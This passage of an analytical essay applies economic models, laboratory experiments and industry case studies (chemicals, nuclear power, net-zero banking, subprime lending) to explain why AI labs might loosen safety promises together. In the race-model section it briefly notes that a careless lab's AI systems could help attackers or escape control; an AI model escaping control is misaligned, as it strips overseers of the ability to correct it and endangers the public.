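Going against the majority can also improve a person's reputation. In a model by Callander and Hörner, described in the 2021 survey, some people are much better informed than others. Someone who sees what the majority chose and still does the opposite probably has strong evidence, so following the minority can be sensible.

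Safety decisions differ from ordinary investments in that observers may never find out who was right. A safeguard that prevents a disaster can look as though it was never needed. But the pressure to agree exists even if observers never find out. In the example, observers who saw only the two decisions and took them at face value would put the chance that the second manager is able at 60% if the managers agreed and 33% if they disagreed.

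### When too many fail to be punished

Managers may also copy a choice they know is risky because the consequences for them are milder if everyone makes it. Acharya and Yorulmazer studied this problem among banks in *Too many to fail* (2007). When only a few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them. When many fail at once, too few healthy banks are left to buy them all, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed ones. Banks that expect this have a reason to take the same risks as one another, which Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude makes many banks more likely to fail together.

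Suppose two banks can each lend to one of two industries, and each industry has an independent 10% chance of collapse. A bank's owners lose everything if it fails alone, but the regulator rescues both banks if they fail together.

- If the banks lend to different industries, each has a 9% chance of failing alone, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.
- If the banks lend to the same industry, neither can fail alone, and there is a 10% chance that both fail.

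Each bank has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the two choose the same industry. By choosing the same one, the owners remove the 9% chance of failing alone and losing everything, but they make a collapse of both banks ten times as likely. They also give up the chance to buy a failed rival cheaply, so herding pays only if the expected rescue is worth more than that chance.

The regulator can't prevent this by announcing that it will never rescue anyone. The banks know that once both of them have failed, a rescue is better than letting the whole system collapse, so they won't believe the announcement and won't change what they do.

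Governments may have a similar problem with AI labs. If one lab drops an important test, a government can switch to a rival's models, but if every leading lab drops it, the government would have to do without all of their models. In February 2026, OpenAI's readiness to take Anthropic's place made it easier for the US government to punish Anthropic, though the punishment was for keeping limits on military use, not for dropping a safeguard.

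In this model, no lab has to lead or know more than the others. Labs that expect leniency can all choose the same risk at about the same time, and evidence that the risk is high won't necessarily stop them, since they may already know it is. They would choose differently if they believed the government would punish all of them. A government might make this threat believable by keeping other suppliers available, or by choosing a penalty it could realistically apply to all of them, such as a fine.

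The weakest assumption when applied to AI is that a lab acting alone would face a serious penalty. Labs can usually amend their safety promises before breaking them, and the law still lets them decide much of what those promises say. The comparison with banks also fails for a large enough disaster, because a government can give a failed bank new money but can't reverse a global catastrophe.

### When a rival's risk makes caution costly

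A lab may also lower its safeguards because it would otherwise lose a race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe, and everyone loses if the AI is unsafe.

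Suppose Lab A has a capability of 0.8 and Lab B has 0.6. Each cares only about winning safely, and Lab A wins ties. If Lab B chooses a caution of 0.6, its score is 0. Lab A can then choose a caution of 0.8, which also gives it a score of 0, and win the tie with an 80% chance that its AI is safe.

Now suppose Lab B cuts its caution to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.3. If Lab A stays at 0.8, it loses the race and gets nothing. Its best reply is to cut its caution to 0.5, which ties Lab B's score and wins the race. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 50%, even though Lab A is still ahead and has learned nothing new about the danger.

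Lab B can respond by cutting its caution further. The process stops when Lab B has no caution left and Lab A's has fallen to 0.2, which equals its lead in capability. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the two labs were equally capable, Lab A would have no caution left either. In the model, a lead allows a lab to be careful, which is a reason to take seriously Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

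A lab's attitude toward its rivals also affects how much caution it chooses. Suppose each lab values a rival's safe success at 80% of its own. Lab A can then choose full caution. Lab B could beat it only by choosing a caution below 0.8, which would leave Lab B with less than an 80% chance of safe success. That is worth less to Lab B than letting Lab A win safely, so Lab B has no reason to cut its caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call the opposite attitude enmity and found that more enmity can increase the danger, as can more teams.

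They also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that discovers it is slightly behind knows it can catch up by taking more risk, and a team slightly ahead knows it has little room for caution. Labs need information about one another to make and check joint promises, but information about capabilities alone may make the race worse. Labs can use information about safeguards to confirm that their rivals haven't cut them.

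The race model predicts that the trailing lab will often cut its caution first, and the leader will respond as soon as it sees or expects the cut. If each lab expects the other to cut, they may act at the same time. Public evidence of danger doesn't solve the problem, because the labs in the model already know the risk. Caution can recover if the leader pulls further ahead, or if both labs raise their safeguards and can trust each other to keep them there. If Lab B could reliably commit to a caution of 0.3 again, Lab A's best reply would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

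For AI labs, the race model's least realistic assumption is that there is a single finish line. Labs release one AI system after another, several of them can make money at once, and a lab that is behind this year may lead the next. The model also leaves out the harm that a careless lab could do even if it loses, since its AI systems could still help attackers or escape control. The winner-takes-all assumption would become more realistic if automating AI research gave the first lab to do it a lasting lead.

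### How to tell the causes apart

The table compares what the models imply about labs that loosen their safety promises.

| Cause of copying | Who moves first | How quickly others follow | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The best-informed lab, if labs can choose when to act | At once, possibly after a long wait | Modest public evidence that the labs were wrong |
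| Concern for reputation | Any lab, though others then follow its lead | Soon after the first decision is public | A change of mind by the leader, or observers who reward dissent |
| Safety in numbers from punishment | No lab needs to lead | Together, when they expect leniency | A believable threat to punish everyone |
| Race for an advantage | Often a lab that is behind | As soon as a lab sees or expects a rival's cut | Matching safeguards that labs can verify, or a larger lead |

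Cascades and reputational herding can also spread caution, and the race model allows for this when labs can trust one another's commitments. The expectation of leniency mainly explains why labs would take the same risk.

The speed of a change is poor evidence of its cause, because each of these models can produce a rapid shift. Even the full sequence of choices may not be enough to identify the cause. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that in one simple version of the two models, managers who care only about their reputations make exactly the same choices as investors who honestly learn from one another.

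Labs' behavior after a shift is more useful evidence of why they moved together. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that when people conform to avoid penalties or because they benefit from matching others, the pattern becomes more robust as more people join, while a cascade stays fragile however large it grows. For example, a trusted evaluator might show that a safeguard most labs have dropped was probably necessary. If one lab restores it alone within weeks, and others then do the same without any agreement, they were probably following one another's apparent knowledge. If each lab accepts the evidence but says it can't act until its rivals do, competition is a better explanation. Laboratory experiments can separate such explanations more cleanly, because the experimenter controls what each person knows and earns.

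Outside controlled experiments, researchers first have to account for public news that would have moved every AI lab anyway. Bikhchandani and Sharma think this may be possible in financial markets, though difficult. They are more doubtful about separating the remaining causes without data on what participants expected. For AI labs, the most useful record would be one a lab made before a rival's announcement, stating what its own tests showed and what it planned to do. If the lab then did the opposite, its staff's reasons would help show whether they thought the rival knew better, feared standing alone, or expected to fall behind.

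## Laboratory experiments on copying and conditional promises

In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can change one condition, such as group size, and see what difference it makes. Economists have used such experiments to study information cascades, people who cooperate if others do, and groups whose success depends on their least careful member.

### Guessing the urn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known cascade experiment in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with two dark balls and one light ball. They picked an urn at random without revealing which. Participants then took turns privately seeing one ball from it and announcing which urn they thought it was. Each participant knew the earlier guesses but not the colours of the earlier balls. A correct guess earned a small cash prize.

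Each ball indicates the right urn two times out of three, so two matching guesses at the start should be enough to begin a herd. Anderson and Holt found that herds formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it sensible to join one. Some herds chose the wrong urn because the first few balls happened to be misleading. If everyone in this game reasons perfectly, a herd is wrong 20% of the time.

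Later research suggests that people join herds less readily than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments. On average, participants went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. Most participants didn't follow others when they would have done better to. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that participants earned only 53% of what they could have earned in those situations.

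When the first two guesses in the urn game agree but the third person's ball points to the other urn, the odds that this ball is misleading are 2 to 1, or lower if the first two people might have made mistakes. So the average participant would often stick with their own ball. That person will be right only a third of the time instead of two-thirds, but sticking with their own ball makes herds more reliable. If everyone needed odds of more than 2 to 1 before following others, a herd would start only when one urn was ahead by three balls instead of two, and it would be wrong 11% of the time instead of 20%.

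The size of this bias is uncertain. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of participants' evidence from the data, even though the true figures were public knowledge in the experiments. They showed that this method can make rational behaviour look like a mistake.

If the leaders of AI labs also put too much weight on their own evidence, cascades among labs should be less common than the theory predicts. But participants in the urn game knew exactly how reliable a drawn ball was as evidence, whereas a lab doesn't know how reliable its test for biological weapons risk is. A lab with ambiguous results has more reason to look at what others decided.

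### Why conditional cooperation runs down

Competitor clauses are conditional promises, and economists have used the public goods game to measure similar behaviour in people. In the usual version, each of four players has 20 tokens. A player gets 1 point for each token they keep, while each token they contribute to a common project gives all four players 0.4 points each.

Each token contributed returns 1.6 points to the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 32 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. A safeguard can work the same way, since one lab pays for it and everyone benefits.

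Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three players might contribute. The students also made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. The table counted for one randomly chosen player in each group, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. They played only once, so they couldn't gain by building a reputation.

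Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and got similar results.

| What the student's table showed | 44 students (2001) | 140 students (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes more when others contribute more | 50% | 55% |
| Never contributes anything | 30% | 23% |
| Contributes more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
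| Some other pattern | 7% | 10% |

About half the students were therefore conditional cooperators, but few fully matched the others. In the 2001 experiment, only four of the 22 conditional cooperators wrote down exactly what the others would give. Across all their tables, only about 12% of the entries were higher than the others' average contribution.

A small shortfall is enough to make cooperation collapse, even without free riders, if people keep responding to one another. Suppose four people each contribute 10 tokens in the first round, and in every later round each contributes 90% of the others' average from the round before. They each contribute 9 tokens in the second round, 8.1 in the third, and 3.9 by the tenth. If they had matched one another exactly, they would still be contributing 10.

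Fischbacher and Gächter tested whether contributions in real groups fall for this reason. Their students filled in the table and also played ten rounds of the ordinary game, with new groups in each round so that nobody could build a relationship. Before seeing each result, the students estimated what the others would give, and earned a little extra if they were right. Contributions started at an average of 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by about 0.64 tokens a round. In almost every round, the students gave less on average than they expected the others to give.

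Growing pessimism could also have caused the decline. To check, Fischbacher and Gächter worked out how the students formed their expectations. A student's new estimate was roughly an average of their previous estimate and what the others had just given, with slightly more weight on the previous estimate. These expectations fall when contributions fall, but hardly fall otherwise.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game with different kinds of players. When the players formed expectations as the students had, but contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed level. When the players partly followed the students' real tables, contributions fell almost as fast as in the experiment. They also simulated identical players who all followed the average table, contributing about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token they expected from the others. Contributions again fell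 almost as fast, but levelled off near the end, while the students' kept falling.

Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it. The simulation with identical players supports this less than it seems to, because the average table includes the zeros that free riders wrote down. Contributions in a group of only conditional cooperators would probably decline more slowly. The researchers also didn't randomly assign some people to match fully and others to fall short, so their account of the cause depends on how well the simulations represent the students. But the arithmetic of the 90% example doesn't depend on free riders.

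Labs could unintentionally do less than their rivals. Suppose each lab tries to match its rivals' safeguards but sees only 90% of them, because rivals keep some secret. Each lab will match only what it sees, so safeguards will decline as contributions do in the example. Better information about rivals' safeguards would prevent this, as would a rule that each lab must do slightly more than its rivals appear to do.

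Restarting a game can revive cooperation for a while. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered after a restart. This suggests that contributions had not fallen only because players learned that being selfish earned them more. A new joint statement by the labs might have a similar effect, but the improvement would fade if each lab still did slightly less than it expected the others to do.

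Punishment can make cooperation last longer. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), participants punished free riders heavily, even though doing so cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the harsher the punishment. Customers, employees and governments can punish a lab that lets its safeguards weaken, if they find out.

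### When the lowest effort sets the result

In the public goods game, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments in which players had no such incentive to hold back, and many groups still did badly. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiments in detail.

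Each participant chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Everyone received a fixed 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each level of the lowest effort anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents for each level of their own effort. Each participant earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. If one person chose 1, anyone who chose 7 earned only $0.10.

A participant who was sure everyone else would choose 7 would also choose 7, because choosing 6 would earn 10 cents less. The only good reason to choose a lower number was fear that someone else would.

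In groups of 14 to 16 people, this fear was enough to drive effort down. From the fourth round onwards, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72% of participants had dropped to 1. The researchers then made effort free for some of these groups. In the first round after this change, 84% of participants chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the researchers brought back the cost, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds.

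The same people played with and without the cost, so their character or a failure to understand the game can't explain the collapse. They chose lower efforts because the cost made a high effort risky. Almost everyone had recently chosen 7, but choices still fell once the risk returned.

Some participants then played in pairs under the original rules, including the cost of effort. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the highest effort, even though their members had just failed in a large group. When people changed partners every round, their efforts drifted up and down with no clear trend, so being in a small group was not enough by itself. With a fixed partner, a person could choose a high effort now to encourage the partner to do the same next time.

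Choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group because more people could choose a lower number. A participant choosing between 7 and 1 earns 70 cents for certain by choosing 1. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else chooses 7 and 10 cents if anyone chooses 1, so it has higher expected earnings only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above 50%. Suppose each other person has an independent 90% chance of choosing 7, and otherwise chooses 1. The chance that everyone else chooses 7 is then 90% in a pair, 66% in a group of five and 23% in a group of 15, so 7 is the better choice in the first two cases but not the third. If each person's chance fell to 80%, the chance in a group of five would be 41%, and 1 would be the better choice.

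*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments with this type of game. The table shows the lowest effort in each group's fifth round.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
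| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding even one person to a group made a large difference. Groups of three had mixed results, and groups of six mostly failed. The AI industry, with four or five leading labs, falls between them.

The collapse also depended on one person being able to spoil the result for everyone. In another set of experiments that Crawford describes, earnings depended on the group's median effort, the middle value when efforts are ranked. Groups of nine usually settled at their first-round median, whether it was high or low, and didn't slide to the bottom.

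### What restores high effort

Letting people talk helps small groups coordinate, but according to Weber, large groups found it difficult even when they could communicate. Changing the rewards worked better, and in a few studies it improved coordination among groups of seven or eight. Weber suggests that managers could change the rewards temporarily to get a group started. But coordination collapsed after Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil brought back the cost of effort, so the improvement may disappear when the rewards return to normal.

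Weber's own experiment tested whether a group that starts small can stay coordinated as it grows. Two students played the game for several rounds, and others joined slowly, usually one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, and everybody knew this. In three others, the newcomers waited in another room and didn't know the earlier results. Weber also ran five sessions with twelve people from the start.

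The lowest effort fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve people. It also fell to 1 in all three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history by the time those groups had eight members. Of the nine groups whose newcomers did know it, three still had a lowest effort of 7 when they reached twelve people, three were between 3 and 5, and three had dropped to 1. A good record that everyone could see therefore helped keep effort up, but it often wasn't enough.

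In one group, the lowest effort dropped by one level when new people joined. The members came to expect this, and some began to lower their efforts in advance. Labs could do the same if they came to believe that standards always slip when a new competitor arrives.

Weber also describes an experiment in which a participant acted as manager and decided how quickly the group should grow. All four managers added people too fast at first, and effort fell. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached twelve people with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. Two or three AI labs might similarly establish a shared safety standard and build a public record of keeping it before others join. But a lab outside the agreement would keep developing AI in the meantime, whereas Weber's students did nothing until they joined the game.

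### From students to AI companies

These experiments are good evidence that group size, the cost of effort and knowledge of past results can change what people do, because the researchers varied these conditions themselves. The percentages are a poor guide to how often AI labs would cooperate, because the labs' situation differs in some ways that make cooperation more likely and others that make it less likely.

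Several differences should make cooperation easier for labs. The students were anonymous and mostly couldn't talk, and in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment they changed groups every round. A few large AI companies deal with one another for years, which makes them more like the fixed pairs than the large groups, and their leaders can explain their plans in public. Governments can also punish a company or require a minimum standard, neither of which was possible in the basic games.

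Other differences make cooperation harder for labs. The students in the minimum-effort game learned the exact lowest effort after each round, but labs can only partly observe one another's safeguards. The students also knew what each outcome would pay. Lab leaders may disagree about how dangerous a model is, so one may see another's decision to drop a useless safeguard as a betrayal. Finally, every student did best when everyone chose 7, but a lab that cares most about beating its rivals might prefer to move fast while they are careful. That situation is closer to the public goods game.

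The effect of larger stakes is hard to predict. The students in the 2001 public goods experiment earned an average of about $21. A lab could lose billions of dollars by keeping an expensive safeguard, which increases the temptation to drop it. But if the lab dropped a safeguard that turned out to be necessary, its leaders could lose far more than money.

Researchers can recruit people with more relevant experience than students have. For example, *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) reports a cascade experiment with financial market professionals. But even experienced professionals make their choices alone in such an experiment, while at a lab, safety staff, executives and board members may all have a say and may disagree about whether to follow a rival.

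## Voluntary promises in chemicals, nuclear power and banking

Companies in other industries have had years to keep or abandon shared promises, with far more money at stake than students have in an experiment. American chemical companies joined a safety programme with no real penalties, while nuclear operators joined one with strong penalties. Six large banks left a climate alliance within about a month. Mortgage lenders' standards fell together before the 2008 financial crisis, though the lenders had made no joint promise.

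### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care to improve its members' reputation by improving their safety and environmental record.

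Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but not results. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the late 1990s.

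*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

American law required the plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox took the 246 chemicals that were on the list throughout and weighted each by how small a spill would require emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry in the same year, so that a company didn't look dirty merely because it was large or made a product whose production pollutes heavily.

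Larger companies, better-known companies and companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relied on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement is fairly good, but the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker, partly because members may have reported their early emissions more fully and so had less room to improve than the figures suggest.

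The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to non-members. A careless member could look like a careful one, and after an accident it could cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

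Drawing on later studies of the programme, Lenox (2004) wrote in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so an individual company has less reason to make it succeed.

By 2002, the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's response in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. King's argument fits the early failure of Responsible Care, but it doesn't establish that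 the reformed programme cut pollution.

### Why nuclear operators kept their standards up

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the improvement in safety that followed as a success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies' shared risk that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them.

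Nuclear plant operators also shared the financial cost of a major accident, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect made them insure one another. Jack Devanney, a critic of government nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with making the industry act. Membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

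INPO's inspectors included experienced plant operators, who knew where problems were likely to be. INPO evaluates every plant, accredits training programmes and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. Utility executives make up its board, and it has an advisory council of nine to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. INPO also emphasises confidentiality, which Stoneturn discusses in a report on nuclear safety. Confidentiality may make plant staff more open with inspectors, but it also means that the public can't easily tell which plants are falling behind.

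Peer pressure did not always get operators to improve. In December 1985, INPO concluded that the performance of the company running the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was still declining. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the plant's two reactors. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's president called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked losing all its income from a plant.

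The nuclear industry's results improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. About 28 years after INPO's founding, the median plant produced more than 91% and most had no such shutdowns, according to a report published by the NRC. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

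INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement. It inspected every plant, so there were no non-members for comparison, as there were in the chemical industry. The NRC also regulated the same plants, and owners had a financial reason to improve them because reliable plants earn more. King and Lenox add that there were few nuclear companies and that regulation limited competition between them. An operator could spend more on safety without worrying much that a cheaper rival would take its customers.

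### The banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, is the closest parallel to a joint retreat by AI labs. Its members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, the six largest American banks all left.

| Bank | Date of exit | Had a Texas review that closed after it left |
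|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6 December 2024 | No |
| Wells Fargo | Confirmed on 19 December | Yes |
| Citigroup | By 31 December | No |
| Bank of America | By 31 December | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley | 2 January 2025 | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase | 7 January 2025 | Yes |

The dates come from four articles: *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates* (Reuters, in BusinessWorld), *Wells Fargo exits climate alliance after Texas review* (Legal Newsline), *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* (GTR) and *Within a Month, 6 Largest US Banks Leave UN Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Blankley, 2025). Blankley dates Morgan Stanley's exit to 6 January, while GTR dates it to 2 January.

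The banks were under legal and political pressure. For about two years, Republican politicians had warned that membership might break antitrust law, especially if it led banks to lend less to fossil fuel companies. In November 2024, Donald Trump won the presidential election, and states led by Texas sued three large investment firms, alleging that they had broken antitrust law and raised electricity prices. The House Judiciary Committee was also investigating climate groups in the financial industry, including the alliance's partner organisation (Insurance Journal, 2024).

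Texas could also take business away from the banks directly. A 2021 state law forbids public contracts worth $100,000 or more with companies that "boycott" fossil fuels. Attorney General Ken Paxton began reviewing several members of the alliance under this law in October 2023, and his office barred Barclays, a British bank, in January 2024, according to The Bond Buyer's *JP Morgan joins exodus from climate group*. BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas After Exiting Climate Group* (2025) explained that Paxton's office approves most public bond sales in Texas, one of the largest markets for them, so it could influence which banks earned fees there.

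The banks mostly gave no direct reason for leaving. Unnamed sources in The Star's *Wall Street's top banks quit key alliance* (2025) said the banks wanted to protect themselves from political pressure as Trump returned to office. Paxton claimed that Wells Fargo left because he had asked it to, though he had an interest in taking credit.

A common cause is a better explanation than imitation for which banks left. Three small American banks and most European members saw the same exits and stayed. The small banks had much less to lose in the Texas bond market, though some may also have cared more about the climate. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in August that some large European banks that did a lot of business in the United States might leave too. Their main concern appeared to be that Americans would accuse them of bias against oil.

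But pressure alone doesn't explain the timing. The Texas reviews had been open for more than a year before any of the six banks left, and then all six did so within 32 days. Trump's election could have prompted each bank to leave independently. The first exit could also have made the others easier, because critics would have to divide their attention and any bank that stayed would become more conspicuous.

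According to the Texas Attorney General's office, Paxton closed Wells Fargo's review once the bank left and called on the remaining members to withdraw. The other banks under review also learned from this what they would get in return for leaving. They may have followed Wells Fargo for that reason, without caring what it thought about the climate. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup had no such review to end, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

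Share prices offer some evidence that exits affected the banks that stayed. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that, on average, leaving had no clear effect on a bank's own share price. On several exit dates, however, the remaining members' shares did worse than expected. The researchers conclude that investors saw membership as more costly once the alliance began to lose credibility. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, also found no significant effect from exits, but founding members' shares had fallen by an average of 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the promise to be costly.

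Membership in the net-zero alliance may have required less of the banks than investors expected. In 2022, several large American banks reportedly threatened to leave over stricter enforcement, and the alliance then clarified that it would add no requirements. *Business as Usual*, a working paper based on European lending records, found that banks with net-zero commitments neither cut lending to the industries they had targeted nor lent more to renewable energy projects. An article republished by Changemakr Asia, based on research that included interviews with more than 80 executives and activists, argues that net-zero alliances had never made much business sense, so the banks "didn't need much of a push". If so, leaving the alliance changed the banks' public commitments more than their lending. All six banks said they were keeping their own climate targets.

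The exits spread to Canada and then further (ESG Dive, 2025). On 27 August 2025, the alliance asked its remaining members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the United Nations body that works with banks. The members agreed, and on 3 October the alliance announced that it had ceased operations (Bloomberg, *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus*, 2025; Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025).

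### Lending standards before 2008

Companies can also lower their standards together without announcing anything. Subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records, grew from 9% of new American mortgages in 2000 to 20% in 2006. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used more than 50 million loan applications from those years to study whether lenders had become less careful.

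Their main measure was the share of applications that lenders refused. A falling refusal rate doesn't prove that standards have fallen, because applicants may have become safer or the local economy may have improved. The researchers tried to rule out such explanations in several ways:

- They compared each metropolitan area with itself over time, removed national trends, and adjusted for house prices, incomes and unemployment.
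- They worked out how lenders had treated different kinds of applicants in 2000, used this to predict later refusal rates, and checked whether actual rates were lower than predicted.
- They looked separately at prime lenders, who serve people with good credit records and faced the same local economy.
- They allowed for the possibility that lenient lending had attracted more applications. For this they used the number and income of people moving into each area, who often need a mortgage but are unlikely to choose a city for its lending standards.

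Subprime lenders refused fewer people where applications grew faster, and they also became more lenient when new competitors arrived. Where new lenders' share of subprime applications was 10 percentage points higher, the existing subprime lenders' refusal rate was about 1.5 points lower. Among prime lenders, the difference was only about 0.2 points. The new lenders could borrow more cheaply, at an average of 2.7% compared with 2.9%. The researchers think this competition forced local lenders to lower their standards to keep customers.

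Earlier refusal rates had almost no correlation with later entry, so the result is unlikely to come from new lenders choosing areas where existing lenders were turning many people away. A common cause is harder to rule out. An expected rise in house prices, for example, could have both attracted new lenders and made existing ones more lenient. The test using people who had moved examined the number of applications rather than entry, and in that test the number of competing lenders no longer had a clear link to refusals. The abstract of the journal version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), emphasises growing demand for loans and doesn't mention entry. The link between new competitors and looser standards is therefore well documented, but the evidence that one caused the other is only moderate.

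Lenders could also have relaxed their standards for reasons other than rivalry. Each lender knows its own past customers but not other lenders'. In quiet times, an unfamiliar applicant may well have been refused by another lender, so careful checks are worthwhile. In a boom, many unfamiliar applicants are new to the market, so checking them becomes less worthwhile for every lender at once. Refusal rates were also lower where lenders sold more of their loans to investors within a year. A lender that sells a loan loses less if the borrower stops paying, so strong demand from investors could have been a common cause of lower standards across the industry.

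### Where AI labs stand

The table compares the four cases with AI labs as of December 2026. Mortgage lenders had made no joint promise, so for them "defection" means lowering their standards.

| Case | Who could punish a defector | How visible defection was | Whether one company's accident hurt all | Whether law stood behind the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The association, which expelled nobody | Low, because companies assessed themselves | Yes, through reputation | No |
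| INPO | Insurers and the NRC | High to inspectors, low to the public | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Yes, the NRC could close a plant |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Critics and investors, while Texas threatened banks that stayed | High for leaving, low for lending as usual | No | No, and some politicians called membership illegal |
| Subprime lending | Mainly the market, once borrowers defaulted | Low at the time | Not at first | Little, as lenders largely set their own standards |
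| AI labs | Some governments, customers and staff | High for a changed policy, low for a careless test | Partly, through reputation | Partly, but labs write most of the terms |

INPO had the strongest protection on almost every point, so we can't tell from its success which one mattered most. Other differences, such as the lack of competition between nuclear operators, may have mattered as much.

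A lab that drops a safety promise faces no penalty as severe as a nuclear plant's loss of insurance. It can usually avoid legal penalties by amending its framework first, though staff may resign and customers may leave if they care enough. Governments can also punish a lab for keeping a promise. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in February 2026 resembled Texas's treatment of the banks. In both cases, a government used its power as a customer against a voluntary limit. Anthropic kept its limits, but the banks left.

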